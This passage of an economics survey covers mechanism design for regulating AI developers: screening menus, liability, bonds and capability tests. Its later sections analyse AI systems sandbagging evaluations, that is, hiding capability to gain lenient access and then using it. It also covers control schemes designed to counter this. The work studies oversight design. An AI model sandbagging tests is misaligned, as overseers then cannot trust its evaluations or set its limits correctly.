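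The algorithm always converges to a best menu if payoffs are linear in the allocation, the surplus is concave, and the steps are small enough. For nonlinear payoffs, Carlier and colleagues use an extension with a weaker guarantee. It converges if it starts close enough to a suitable solution, but that solution may be only locally best. A regulator could run it from several starting points and keep the best result, but could not be certain that this was the best menu overall.

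Carlier and colleagues apply the method to a monopolist that sells products with several features and to a government that taxes both work and savings. In the tax problem, they find that society is sometimes better off if the tax on savings depends on whether a person works. They acknowledge that specialised methods are faster for Rochet and Choné's square, but those methods require a regular grid of types or quadratic costs. Their own method can handle irregular grids, uneven distributions and other payoffs.

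The algorithm still needs to know how common each type is, and the best menu may change a lot if those numbers are wrong.

### Checking that a menu is truthful

When the design problem isn't convex, the best menu is harder to find and can change sharply when the regulator's beliefs change slightly. A regulator that stops at a locally best menu may raise less money than it could, but developers still have no reason to lie because, as Yang and Dworczak point out, the outcome of any menu is incentive compatible.

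A regulator that starts with an allocation instead of a menu has to check whether any fees can make that allocation truthful. Carlier and colleagues turn Rochet's cycle condition into a simple routine for this check. The routine starts with a rent of zero for every type. In each round, it raises each type's rent to the most that type could get by imitating another, given the previous round's rents. With *N* types, the rents stop changing within *N* − 1 rounds if such fees exist, so if they are still changing after that, no such fees exist.

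In version 1 of the earlier example, the rents after one round are 0 for the basic developer, 2 for each specialist and 4 for the strong developer. The strong developer's rent rises to 6 in the second round, and no rent changes after that. For the three developers on a circle whose allocations were rotated by 75°, every rent rises by 0.45 each round indefinitely.

With 100 types, the check takes fewer than a million comparisons, which a laptop can do almost instantly. It works even if the problem isn't convex. The regulator needs to know which types are possible and what each option is worth to each type, but doesn't need to estimate how common each type is.

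## Where does single crossing fail for capability and risk?

Single crossing lets a regulator rank developers once, before it writes any menu. Capability provided that ranking when every developer had the same risk. When risk also varies, the payoff *cq − rq² − p(q)* no longer satisfies single crossing, because the marginal value of scope, *c* − 2*rq*, depends mostly on capability when the scope is narrow and increasingly on risk as it widens.

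### A ranking that reverses

Suppose developer A has *c* = 4 and *r* = 1, while developer B has *c* = 3 and *r* = ¼. B's model is less capable but much safer. A would pay 4 − 2*q* for a little more scope and B would pay 3 − *q*/2. The two are equal at *q* = 2/3, where both developers would pay 8/3. Below that scope A would pay more, and above it B would. If the regulator charges a constant price per unit, they choose:

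| Price per unit | A's scope | B's scope |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 8/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both developers do best by choosing honestly despite the reversal. But an observer can't treat a wide scope as a sign of high capability without first looking at the fees.

The reversal does little to prevent separation either. Under a smooth fee schedule, A and B can make the same choice only at 2/3. *Adverse selection problems without the Spence-Mirrlees condition* (Araujo and Moreira, 2010) gives the general rule that if two isolated types choose the same option, both must place the same value on a little more of it.

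What the regulator loses is the simple test that higher types never get less. For A and B, the cycle condition becomes

*(q_A − q_B)[1 − ¾(q_A + q_B)] ≥ 0*.

A can therefore have the wider scope only if the average of the two scopes is at most 2/3, and B can have it only if the average is at least 2/3. If the regulator gives A a scope of 1/3, it can give B only 1/3 or less, or 1 or more. If it tried to give B 0.8, B would pay up to 1.27 for the extra scope and A would pay up to 1.34, so any fee low enough to attract B would also attract A.

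*Monotone Allocations without Single-Crossing* calls a scope of 1 the "mirror" of 1/3 in a case like this. The two are equally far from the crossing point, and moving from one to the other is worth the same amount to A and B. This helps explain why the best menu for novice and expert consumers had a gap. Near the crossing point, a change in quality hardly changes the differences between types' payoffs, so it hardly changes their rents. The seller can skip the qualities around that point and give the types on either side something closer to what it wants them to have, while giving up almost no extra rent.

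A reversal can even help the regulator. Suppose oversight costs the regulator 2 per unit of scope, and it offers scope 1 for a fee of 3 and scope 2 for a fee of 5. A breaks even on the first option and would lose 1 on the second, while B breaks even on the second and would lose ¼ on the first. Both therefore get the efficient scope, the regulator can tell A from B, and neither A nor B keeps any rent.

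If oversight costs 2.5 per unit instead, the efficient scopes are ¾ for A and 1 for B. A fee of 2.75 would take all of B's surplus, but A could then choose B's option and keep a surplus of ¼. With single crossing, the regulator would deter A by narrowing B's option. Here, if A and B are equally common, the regulator does best by widening B's scope to 4/3. Both developers value that option at 3.56, so A gains nothing by taking it at a fee of 3.56. B gets more scope than is efficient, since it values the last bit at only 2.33 per unit, less than the 2.5 that oversight costs. In *Adverse Selection Without Single Crossing*, Schottmuller (2011) proposes the failure of single crossing as an explanation for flat-rate plans, under which customers pay less for extra use than it costs to supply.

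The reversal therefore mainly makes the regulator's problem harder to solve. The regulator could restore the ordinary ranking by never offering a scope above 2/3, but this would deny B, the safer developer, the wide release that suits it.

### Risk that the developer doesn't pay for

So far, *r* has measured the developer's own losses. Now let it be the harm that each unit of scope does to other people, and let *ℓ* be the share of that harm that the developer has to pay for. A little more scope is then worth *c − ℓr* to the developer, apart from costs that are the same for everyone. For three developers, written as (*c*, *r*), this comes to:

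| Share of harm paid (*ℓ*) | (5, 1) | (8, 4) | (8, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| ½ | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 7 |

Single crossing holds in every row, but the developers are ranked by one number that mixes capability and risk. It holds because a developer with a higher number would pay more for extra scope, however wide its deployment already was.

When *ℓ* is 0, risk doesn't enter the payoff, so no menu of scopes and fees can screen for it. The developers at (8, 4) and (8, 1) would report their risk truthfully if asked, but only because they gain nothing by lying.

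When *ℓ* is 1, risk affects choices, but (5, 1) and (8, 4) now choose alike because *c − r* is 4 for both. Under full liability, *c − r* is also what a unit of scope is worth to society, so the two developers should have the same scope. A regulator that only wants to set the scope correctly doesn't need to tell them apart, but one that wants to prepare for accidents or decide which model to inspect would miss a fourfold difference in risk.

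Rochet and Stole describe the same problem in a financial market. An investor may buy an asset because of private information about its value, or to offset a risk in the rest of their portfolio. Under standard assumptions, the two motives combine into one number, and the dealer can't tell which motive is behind an order.

Combining the traits simplifies the problem because the regulator can apply the one-trait theory to the combined number, but the distribution of that number can still change the result. Suppose *c* is spread evenly from 2 to 3 and *r* from 0 to 1, independently, with full liability. The regulator maximises revenue, and scope *q* costs it *q*²/2. If it knew *r*, it would exclude at most the lowest type. When both traits are private, it excludes every developer with *c − r* below about 1.55, or 15% of them. Mark Armstrong's argument about raising every fee slightly explains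 the difference. Rochet and Stole show that this exclusion can disappear if the types are distributed differently.

More liability changes which developers look alike, but it can't separate both traits while scope is the only instrument. Adding a bond as a second instrument lets the regulator separate them. Suppose each unit of *r* makes an incident 5 percentage points more likely, whatever the scope. For each scope, the regulator lets the developer choose between paying an extra fee of 1 and posting a bond of 10, which it forfeits if there is an incident. A developer with *r* = 1 expects to lose 0.5 on the bond, so it posts one. A developer with *r* = 4 expects to lose 2, so it pays the fee. The bond works even if the developer has no other liability.

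If the regulator offered a full range of bonds, it could learn *r* exactly. Suppose each extra dollar of bond reduces the fee by a little less than the one before. The developer then increases its bond until the last dollar reduces the fee by as much as the developer expects to lose on that dollar. The regulator can infer from the size of the bond how likely the developer thinks an incident is, and can infer *c* from the developer's choice of scope.

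### Two traits and one instrument

When *r* measures the developer's own losses again, the two traits no longer combine into a fixed index, because the weight on risk in *c* − 2*rq* grows with scope. Laffont, Maskin and Rochet (1987) solved an example with this payoff in *Optimal Nonlinear Pricing with Two-Dimensional Characteristics*. A single instrument couldn't separate every type, so they grouped the types that choose the same quantity and treated each group as one type.

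Rochet and Stole explain a simple way to do this, which they credit to Robert Wilson. The regulator divides scope into small steps and prices each one separately. At price *p*, a developer wants the step at *q* if *c* − 2*rq* is at least *p*. If a unit of scope costs the regulator *k*, it chooses the *p* that maximises (*p* − *k*) times the share of developers that want the step, so the two traits affect its choice only through that share.

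Suppose *c* has an exponential distribution with a mean of 3, independent of *r*, and *k* is 1. A given price increase then reduces the share of developers that want a step by the same proportion at every scope, whatever the distribution of *r*. The regulator's best price is therefore *k* plus the mean of *c*, or 4 per unit at every scope. Developers at (6, 1), (8, 2) and (10, 3) all choose scope 1. The menu is truthful and easy to calculate, but it doesn't distinguish between these developers, whose risk differs by up to a factor of three.

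The regulator can't form these groups in advance, because they depend on the fees. At a price of 2 per unit, the same three developers would choose scopes of 2, 1.5 and 1.33. Rochet and Choné point out that this dependence makes the grouped problem harder than an ordinary one-trait problem, though the two look alike.

Lewis and Sappington (1988), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand and Cost Functions*, used the same approach for a regulated firm that knows both its costs and the demand for its product. As Rochet and Choné explain, firms with different costs and demand may choose the same output, and the regulator can then use the group's average cost function. Lewis and Sappington found that the regulator may give the firm less freedom over its price than if only one trait were unknown, and may even set the price below marginal cost. Armstrong (1999), in *Optimal regulation with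 unknown demand and cost functions*, identified a difficulty in their analysis and proposed a different formulation, in which prices are never below marginal cost if the firm's incentives are roughly in line with society's.

Pricing each step separately can go wrong because a developer can't buy the sixth step without the fifth. Rochet and Stole give an example in which the best separate prices would lead two of the three types to try this. Abdul Halim and Pass's conditions for a nested solution rule it out. When those conditions hold, the regulator can find each border between neighbouring options by solving one equation that doesn't involve the other borders.

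One of their examples fits the capability and risk model if we measure safety instead of risk. Capability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and *r* from ½ − *A* to ½. Scopes go up to about 1, and scope *q* costs the regulator *A*²*q*⁴/2. The method works when *A* is below 1/3, that is, when the riskiest developer's *r* is less than three times the safest's.

Abdul Halim and Pass also try a slightly larger *A*, 1/2.9, with 20 steps. Among the safest developers, the capability needed to want the first step is 0.48582, but the capability needed to want the second is only 0.48525. A developer whose capability falls between these values would want the second step without the first. The regulator can therefore no longer price the steps separately and has to solve for the whole menu at once. Pass showed that this problem typically isn't convex.

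Having too few instruments therefore always prevents the regulator from separating some developers, but makes the menu hard to compute only in some cases. The bond separates the developers here too. With the same incident probabilities as before, a bond of 10 costs the developer at (6, 1) an expected 0.5 and the one at (10, 3) an expected 1.5, so only the first would accept the bond in exchange for a fee reduction of 1.

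### Outside options that grow with capability

A regulator that knows *r* can still misjudge who wants to imitate whom if more capable developers have better alternatives. A developer might keep a strong model for its own use or release it in another country.

Suppose *r* is 1 for everyone, *c* is either 6 or 8 with equal probability, and the regulator maximises revenue and has no costs. The less capable developer earns nothing outside the contract. The best menu depends on what the more capable one could earn:

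| Outside profit at *c* = 8 | Scope for *c* = 6 | Scope for *c* = 8 | Profit at *c* = 6 | Profit at *c* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| 9 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 9 |
| 12 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 12 |

The efficient scopes are 3 and 4. The first row shows the ordinary one-trait menu, in which the regulator narrows the option for *c* = 6 to deter understatement. When the outside profit is 5, the regulator must leave the more capable developer a profit of at least 5 anyway, so it can narrow that option less. When the outside profit is 7, neither developer gains by imitating the other, and both get the efficient scope.

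Above 8, the temptation reverses, because the regulator has to make the option for *c* = 8 so generous that the less capable developer would like to claim it. The regulator prevents this by making that option wider than is efficient, since the less capable developer values the extra scope less. These opposing temptations are the countervailing incentives that Armstrong and Sappington described for a firm with two related costs.

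Both developers report truthfully and choose different options in every row. With a continuous range of capabilities, some developers may have to share an option. Over a middle range, the regulator can hold each developer to its outside profit. By the envelope formula, the developer's scope must then equal the rate at which outside profit rises with capability. If that rate is constant, all developers in this range get the same scope, but if it increases, more capable developers get wider scopes and remain separate.

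The damage is greater when the regulator doesn't know the outside options. If it offers the menu from the first row when the more capable developer could earn 7 elsewhere, that developer refuses. In the one-trait model, a refusal indicated low capability, but here it comes from the more capable developer.

A developer's reason for staying out can also be a separate private trait, such as the harm it would suffer from showing its trade secrets to a regulator. If this harm is the same under every option, it affects whether the developer signs but not which option it picks. Rochet and Stole study this case for a seller. In their model, each extra dollar of rent brings in more customers, so the seller leaves them more rent. When the two traits are independent and meet some further conditions, quality lies between the efficient level and the level in Mussa and Rosen's model, and any pooling occurs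 among the lower types.

The regulator could learn something about this loss by using a second instrument, a cheaper contract that comes with only a chance of acceptance. This contract would appeal to developers that have less to gain from being accepted. Rochet and Stole note that this fails if applicants suffer the loss even when they are turned down, or if they can keep applying until they succeed. Liability and bonds don't help because they don't affect a developer that stays outside the scheme. To keep such developers in, the regulator would have to offer better terms or make the alternatives less attractive, perhaps by extending its rules to internal use.

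### Harm that depends on the developer

When harm falls on other people, a fee equal to the average harm can be wrong for every developer. Suppose two equally common developers both have *c* = 6 and internal costs of *q*², and each unit of scope does harm of 1 with the first developer's model and 3 with the second's. The average harm is 2 per unit. If the regulator charges that much, both developers choose scope 2, but the right scopes are 2.5 for the safer model and 1.5 for the riskier one.

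This menu is truthful and easy for the regulator to compute. But it doesn't separate the developers, and the fee no longer makes each developer account for the social cost of its model. Full liability fixes both problems. Each developer then pays for the harm from its own model, chooses the right scope, and reveals its risk if the regulator knows *c*. A bond that covers the possible damage can do the same, and the regulator already holds the money if the developer later can't pay.

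The regulator can do better than a flat average if risk is related to capability. For example, if riskier developers tend to choose wider scopes, the fee per unit can rise with scope. Some developers at each scope will still pay the wrong amount unless capability determines risk exactly. Even then, the regulator and the developers have to agree on who should get more. *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Demand* (1988) gives an example from ordinary regulation. If the firm's marginal cost rises with output, the regulator can get it to use its private knowledge of demand entirely in society's interest. If marginal cost falls with output, the regulator gains nothing from that knowledge and sets a single price. In the second case, the price should fall as demand rises, but a firm with higher demand has more to gain from a higher price. An AI regulator would face a similar conflict if harm rose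 so quickly with capability that more capable developers should get less access.

Another weakness of liability is that it works through the developer's beliefs. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) studies a developer whose belief about the harm is private. The developer can first release its system to a limited number of users, which may reveal how harmful the system is, and then decide whether to release it fully. If it pays for all the harm that occurs and shares society's beliefs, it makes the decisions that are best for society, but if it is more optimistic, it expects to pay less and is too willing to release. In the example above, a developer that believes its harm is 1 per unit when it is actually 3 would choose a scope of 2.5 under full liability instead of 1.5.

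The regulator could charge in advance for the harm it expects and add a correction for the developer's optimism. But it would have to ask developers what they believe, and they would pretend to be more pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a single tax rate, set for the average developer, generally fails to produce the right amount of testing. They propose limiting the number of users in the first stage, then approving or withdrawing the system based on the test results.

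In this model the regulator has nothing to learn from the developer, because society's beliefs determine which outcome is best. Developers are never more pessimistic than society, and neither side updates on the other's beliefs. If a developer's belief rested on better evidence than the regulator had, a limit that ignored the belief would waste that evidence. The result therefore supports testing more strongly than it counts against menus.

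### When one ranking would be enough

A single ranking could still work if risk followed capability closely. Suppose *r* = *φ(c)*, where the regulator knows the function *φ*. In the original model, a little more scope is worth *c* − 2*φ(c)q*, which rises with capability as long as

*2qφ′(c) < 1*.

If more capable models are safer, *φ′* is negative and the ranking holds at every scope. If *r* rises by 0.1 for each unit of *c*, the ranking holds for scopes up to 5. For developers on the line between A and B, *r* rises by ¾ for each unit of *c*, so the ranking holds for scopes up to 2/3, the limit found earlier. Within these limits the one-trait theory applies, and a choice that reveals capability also reveals risk.

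An approximate relationship can still be useful. An observer infers capability from *c = p′(q)* + 2*rq*, so an error of 0.1 in *r* causes an error in *c* of 0.4 at scope 2 and 0.8 at scope 4. The inference is therefore least reliable for the widest deployments, where a mistake could do the most harm.

The regulator might use an observable index that tracks both traits, such as the computing power used in training or the score on a standard test, and write a separate menu for each level of the index. If models at the same level carry similar risks, each menu only has to screen for the remaining differences in capability. The regulator would then learn about risk mainly from the index rather than the menu.

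Theoretical results differ on how close the tracking has to be. When the second trait affects only whether a customer signs up, Rochet and Stole find that the best menu approaches the one-trait menu as variation in that trait shrinks. In Rochet and Choné's example with an ellipse of types, however, even a tiny variation in the second trait could cause bunching that the one-trait theory doesn't predict.

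The index also has to be hard to manipulate. If a low test score qualifies a developer for a menu written for safer models, a developer with a dangerous model has a reason to make it score low.

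## What changes when capability can be hidden but not faked?

So far, any developer could pose as any other, and only the fees discouraged it. But a regulator can also restrict an option to developers whose models pass a hard test. A developer with a weak model then can't choose that option at any price. A developer with a strong model can still choose an option meant for weak models, because it can have its model fail the test on purpose.

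Under *one-sided imitation*, a more capable type can pass for a less capable one, but not the reverse. With ten types ranked by capability, this restriction reduces the comparisons a regulator has to check from 90 to 45. The remaining 45 all involve understating capability, which a regulator worried about dangerous models most needs to prevent.

### What a test can prove

A model that passes a test has the capability, but a model that fails may also have it if the testers didn't manage to bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations therefore can't establish an upper bound on what a system can do. Scores often improve when people find better ways to run the same model, so a model that fails today may pass later without retraining. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) likewise treats such tests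 as estimates of a lower bound.

Suppose 30% of models have some dangerous capability, and a test brings it out in 80% of those. A model that shows the capability on the test certainly has it, while a model that doesn't still has about an 8% chance of having it. If half of the models with the capability deliberately underperform, that chance rises to about 20%, but a model that shows the capability still certainly has it. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, cite evidence that AI models have sometimes underperformed strategically.

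The evidence is therefore weakest for the claim that a dangerous capability is absent, which is the claim regulators most want to check. This matters less if the worry is misuse, because testers then only need to find what human users could bring out. But *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* points out that a misaligned system acting on its own might use capabilities that no tester had discovered.

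Developers can sometimes make a good case that a capability is absent. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model so limited that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The safety margin has to be large because improvements to the software around a model can make it more dangerous after release. But *Safety Cases* rates this kind of argument as weak for advanced systems. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities, so its developer could not claim a safety margin.

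### When some lies are impossible

Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied contracts in which the reports open to an agent depend on its true type. Under this *partial verification*, the regulator can rule out some false reports but not all. They found that the revelation principle can then fail, so that a regulator can achieve some outcomes only by letting an agent lie.

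*Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) retells an example that we can adapt to safety grades. Three developers have true grades of 1, 2 and 3, and each can exaggerate by at most one grade. All of them want a wide release, but the regulator wants to give it only to grades 2 and 3. It can require a reported grade of 3, which the grade 2 developer can reach by exaggerating and the grade 1 developer can't. If the regulator instead wanted developers to report their true grades, it would have to grant a wide release to anyone reporting a 2, and then the grade 1 developer would report a 2.

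The revelation principle holds under Green and Laffont's *nested range condition*, which requires that if type A can pass for B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. The safety grades violate it, because grade 1 can pass for grade 2 and grade 2 for grade 3, but grade 1 can't pass for grade 3. Hidden capability satisfies it, because a developer that can hide enough to look like B can hide more to look like C.

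Strausz shows how to restore honest reporting even when the condition fails. The contract specifies both what a developer gets for each claim and which evidence it must then produce. A developer could honestly claim grade 2 and receive a wide release if it produced a grade 3 certificate. The grade 1 developer could make the same claim but couldn't produce the certificate.

### An AI system as the agent

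Bergemann and colleagues build a general theory on one-sided imitation. Their agent is the AI system, not its developer, and the designer is whoever decides what the system may do. A system's type covers the actions it can take, the information it will receive, its beliefs and its preferences. They don't assume that an AI literally wants anything, because "preferences" can just describe consistent behaviour. A report can be anything the system does before deployment that affects how it is later treated, such as its score on a test.

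A *verification order* determines which types can imitate which. One type ranks above another if it can pass every test that the other can. In the leading case, the higher type can take every action the lower type can and has information at least as good. Two systems with different strengths may be unranked, in which case neither can imitate the other.

The system first reports a type that it can pass for. The designer then recommends a plan and attaches a reward to each action, with an infinitely negative reward for anything forbidden. The system then receives its private information and acts. The designer therefore needs *obedience* as well as *honesty*. It also has to deter a system from violating both, by understating its capability in order to get more lenient rewards and then ignoring the plan and using the abilities it hid.

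Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle holds in this setting, with obedience required as well as honesty. Given any scheme with one round of communication, the designer can work out what each type would have done in it and recommend that. The proof relies on nesting because a type that can pass for another must also be able to send every message the other could have sent.

They also characterise which policies the designer can achieve, using two layers of cycle conditions that they call *nested cyclical monotonicity*. The inner layer concerns obedience. Suppose the policy has type *t* take action *aₛ* after receiving information *s*, and let *Uₜ(a, s)* be the value of action *a* to that type once it knows *s*. For every cycle of possible pieces of information *s₁, …, s_K*, with *s_K₊₁ = s₁*, the policy must satisfy

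*∑ [Uₜ(aₛₖ, sₖ) − Uₜ(aₛₖ₊₁, sₖ)] ≥ 0*.

This is Rochet's condition with pieces of information in place of types. If it holds, some reward schedule will make the system use its information as the policy specifies.

The outer layer concerns honesty. Let *Gₜ(t′)* be what type *t* would expect to get under the rewards meant for *t′*, if it took whichever action suited it best each time. For every cycle of types *t₁, …, t_K* in which each type can pass for the next, the rewards must satisfy

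*∑ [Gₜₖ(tₖ) − Gₜₖ(tₖ₊₁)] ≥ 0*.

Suppose every type can physically carry out a policy. Rewards based only on reports and actions can achieve that policy exactly when the inner condition holds for each type and the designer can choose rewards that also satisfy the outer condition. If systems learn nothing after reporting, can all take the same actions and can all imitate each other, the inner condition disappears and the outer one becomes Rochet's condition. With finitely many types, actions and pieces of information, a computer can quickly check whether a given policy is achievable, but finding the best policy is harder.

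One-sided imitation removes most of the outer layer. A cycle must return to its starting type, which is impossible if each type imitates a weaker one. The remaining cycles involve only types that can imitate each other, such as systems with the same capability but different preferences. So if the designer can set rewards freely, differences in capability create no further obstacle to honesty.

### Access that depends on proven capability

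Designers can't always set rewards freely. In an example about sandbagging, Bergemann and colleagues consider a designer who can only limit what a system may do.

The designer wants the system to take action *θ*, which varies by situation and is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The designer's loss is the squared distance between *θ* and the action taken. The system sees *θ* but prefers *θ + b*, where *b* is its bias. Its capability *c* is the highest action it can take. The designer sets a cap, *ā*, which could represent a limit on spending or on which tools the system may use. The system then takes the lowest of *θ + b*, *c* and *ā*.

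If the cap is above the bias and no higher than the capability, the designer's average loss is

*āb² − 2b³/3 + (1 − ā)³/3*.

A looser cap lets the system respond properly when *θ* is high, but also lets its bias affect its actions more. The two effects balance at *ā = 1 − b*. A designer who knew the system's type would therefore set the cap at *c* or 1 − *b*, whichever was lower.

Capability and alignment are different traits, but Bergemann and colleagues make the strong simplifying assumption that bias is a known function of capability, *b(c)*, so the type has only one dimension.

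Systems will report their capability honestly if and only if the cap never falls as capability rises. If it fell anywhere, a more capable system could pass for a less capable one and get a higher cap. The cap can rise with capability as steeply as the designer likes, because a weaker system can't fake the score required for a higher cap. The best schedule then depends on how bias varies with capability.

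**Bias falls with capability.** Suppose *b* = 0.5 − 0.4*c*, with *c* between 0.5 and 1. A designer who knew *c* would leave systems unrestricted up to *c* = 0.83 and cap the rest at 0.5 + 0.4*c*, which reaches 0.9 for the most capable system. Since this cap never falls as *c* rises, the designer can get the same result without knowing *c*. The most capable systems gain access by showing what they can do because they are also the best aligned.

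**Bias rises with capability.** Now take *b* = 0.4*c* − 0.1, with *c* spread evenly between 0.25 and 1. The designer would like to give the most capable systems less access than those slightly below them:

| Capability *c* | Bias *b* | Highest action if *c* were known | Highest action under the best truthful menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.786 | 0.214 | 0.786 | 0.749 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.749 |
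| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.749 |

If the designer posted the caps in the third column, the system with *c* = 1 would score as if its capability were 0.786 and raise its cap from 0.70 to 0.786. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the designer can do no better than a single cap for everyone, at

*a\* = 1 − √E[b² | c > a\*]*.

The expression under the root is the average squared bias of the systems that the cap restricts. Here their biases are spread evenly between 0.4*a\** − 0.1 and 0.3, which gives a cap of about 0.749. Among these systems, the designer gains less from loosening the cap for the more capable ones, but any truthful menu that departs from the common cap has to loosen it more for them.

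Asking for reports is therefore futile in this case. A system with *c* = 1 gains nothing by revealing or hiding this, much like a developer facing a menu with one option.

In this example, however, not knowing *c* adds little to the designer's loss. The average loss is 0.0550 with no cap and 0.0533 with the common cap, and knowing *c* would reduce it by only another 0.00006. The common cap achieves more than 95% of the possible improvement because the biases of the systems it restricts lie within a narrow range, from about 0.2 to 0.3. With a wider range, not knowing *c* could add more to the loss.

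**Bias rises and then falls.** Bergemann and colleagues also consider a bias that rises from 0.08 at *c* = 0.5 to 0.48 at *c* = 0.75, then falls back to 0.08 at *c* = 1, following *b* = 0.08 + 1.6*x*(1 − *x*) with *x* = 2*c* − 1. A designer who knew *c* would tighten the cap for the middle group and loosen it at the top. The best truthful menu flattens this dip. If *c* is spread evenly, all systems with capability between about 0.57 and 0.84 get a cap of 0.57. Above that range the cap rises to 0.92, because a system that can prove such a high capability has also shown that its bias is low.

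The second case is the worrying one for regulation because the regulator wants to grant less access as capability rises, and a menu of permissions alone can't achieve that. Bergemann and colleagues quote safety policies from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI under which more capable models must meet stricter requirements before release. Where stricter requirements mean less access, a developer can get more access by scoring lower.

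### Revealing options to a regulator

A regulator may be able to choose for itself among the options an agent reveals. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies an agent that privately knows which technologies are feasible. The agent can hide some technologies but can't invent any, and a more capable agent has every technology that a less capable one has, plus others. Once the agent reveals a technology, the regulator knows its consequences and decides how to use it.

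In Mussa and Rosen's model, a high type that imitates a low type gets more out of the same product than the low type does, whereas in Gan and Li's model, an agent that hides some of its options gets the same payoff as an agent without them. The agent therefore earns no information rent, and the regulator only has to make sure that revealing more never lowers the agent's payoff and that an agent that reveals nothing does at least as well as it would under the harshest treatment the regulator could impose with its own technologies.

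The best contract therefore gives the agent, over each range of capability, either the payoff it would have received if the regulator had known its options (the known-type payoff) or a constant payoff. There are at most as many constant stretches as ranges in which the known-type payoff falls. The constant stretches in Gan and Li's contract play the same role as the common caps in the sandbagging example.

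One of their applications is close to safety testing. Suppose 40% of models are safe, and the regulator approves a model only if the test result shows it is more likely than not to be safe. One developer can run a test that is right 70% of the time, for safe and unsafe models alike, and another can run a perfect test. Each can also run any less accurate test and cares only about approval. If the regulator knew which tests were available, it would approve the first developer's model 46% of the time and the second's only 40% of the time. The second developer would therefore hide its perfect test and run the 70% test.

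If the two developers are equally common, the regulator does best to promise both of them approval 40% of the time. It turns down some models that pass the less accurate test, so the developer with the perfect test no longer has a reason to hide it. That developer gets no more approvals for having the better test, but the test helps the regulator because all of that developer's approvals go to safe models. If fewer than about 18% of developers had the perfect test, the regulator would do better to promise both 46%, even though it would then approve some models it knew were unsafe.

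Gan and Li's model suits decisions that the regulator controls, such as which test to run or which uses to permit. It fits hidden capability less well because a technology that their agent hides stays unused, whereas a deployed model might still use a capability that it didn't show in testing. The regulator also doesn't learn all of a capability's consequences when it is revealed.

### From the system to its developer

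In a screening contract for AI, the agent is usually a company, which can withhold internal test results or submit a weaker version of its model. But it can't fake a pass if someone independent supervises the test. One-sided imitation and the revelation principle therefore apply to the developer as well as to the system. The rule that proven capability must not reduce access also applies, if the developer always wants more access and access is all the regulator can offer.

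An honest developer guarantees less than an honest model, though, because a model may underperform without its developer knowing. A contract with the developer can only give it a reason to look harder for hidden capability.

Allowing payments makes a larger difference. In *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, Krähmer and Strausz (2024) study a standard one-trait contract with transfers, in which the agent can lie in only one direction. They prove that the regulator can then get developers to report truthfully under any allocation, including one that gives more capable developers less access. The regulator pays each type enough to outweigh anything it could gain by imitating another. Normally such a payment would attract imitators, but here the only types that might want it are less capable and can't pass the test.

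Suppose a unit of scope is worth 5 to a less capable developer and 6 to a more capable one. The regulator thinks the more capable model is dangerous, so it wants to limit that developer to a scope of 2 and allow the other 3. Without a test, no fees can achieve this, because the more capable developer would pay more for the third unit than the less capable one would.

With a test, the regulator can charge 15 for scope 3 and 9 for scope 2, and reserve scope 2 for developers whose models pass. The more capable developer keeps 3 from either option, so it has no reason to hide its capability. The less capable developer breaks even on scope 3 and would prefer scope 2, but it can't pass the test. The futility result for systems with rising bias therefore doesn't apply to a regulator that can adjust fees.

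Restricting the more capable developer lowers the fee the regulator collects but saves no rent, because the developer would also keep 3 if it were allowed scope 3 at the same fee as everyone else. Krähmer and Strausz show that this holds generally. The minimum rent depends on the smallest non-decreasing schedule that lies on or above the actual allocation, and cutting access for the most capable types doesn't lower that schedule. In the example, the fee falls from 15 to 9, so the restriction is worthwhile only if the third unit of scope would do more than 6 in harm to other people.

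A regulator that cares only about revenue therefore has no reason to make such a cut. *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions* (Yoon, 2026) proves a similar result for a seller with one object and several bidders. If bidders can understate their values but not overstate them, the seller's maximum revenue is the same as if they could do both. One-sided evidence helps a regulator in this way only when harm rises so fast with capability that the more capable model should have less access.

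A test of capability can help when developers have outside options, even without such harm. In the earlier example, the stronger developer (*c* = 8) could earn 12 elsewhere. To stop the weaker one (*c* = 6) from posing as the stronger, the regulator had to widen the stronger developer's scope to 5 and leave the weaker one a profit of 2. If the stronger developer has to pass a test, the regulator can give both their efficient scopes, 4 for the stronger and 3 for the weaker, and leave the weaker one no profit. Krähmer and Strausz find that a contract designer always gains from one-sided imitation when the best ordinary contract has to deal with such opposing temptations.

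Bergemann and colleagues can treat an AI system's rewards as free, because raising a number in a training process needn't cost money. A regulator pays from a budget and can't fine a developer more than the developer owns. The regulator might also struggle to defend a discount for the developer with the more dangerous model. A discount for admitting to a dangerous capability could also encourage developers to build it, which this section's models leave out because they take capability as given.

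The assumption that capability determines bias is the hardest to carry over to AI developers. Two developers with equally capable models may pose very different risks, and a capability test doesn't stop the riskier one from claiming to be the safer. For a finite list of developers with capability *c* and risk *r*, the cycle condition therefore has to hold separately at each level of capability. Within a level, this is ordinary one-trait screening for risk, so a riskier developer can't get wider scope than a safer one.

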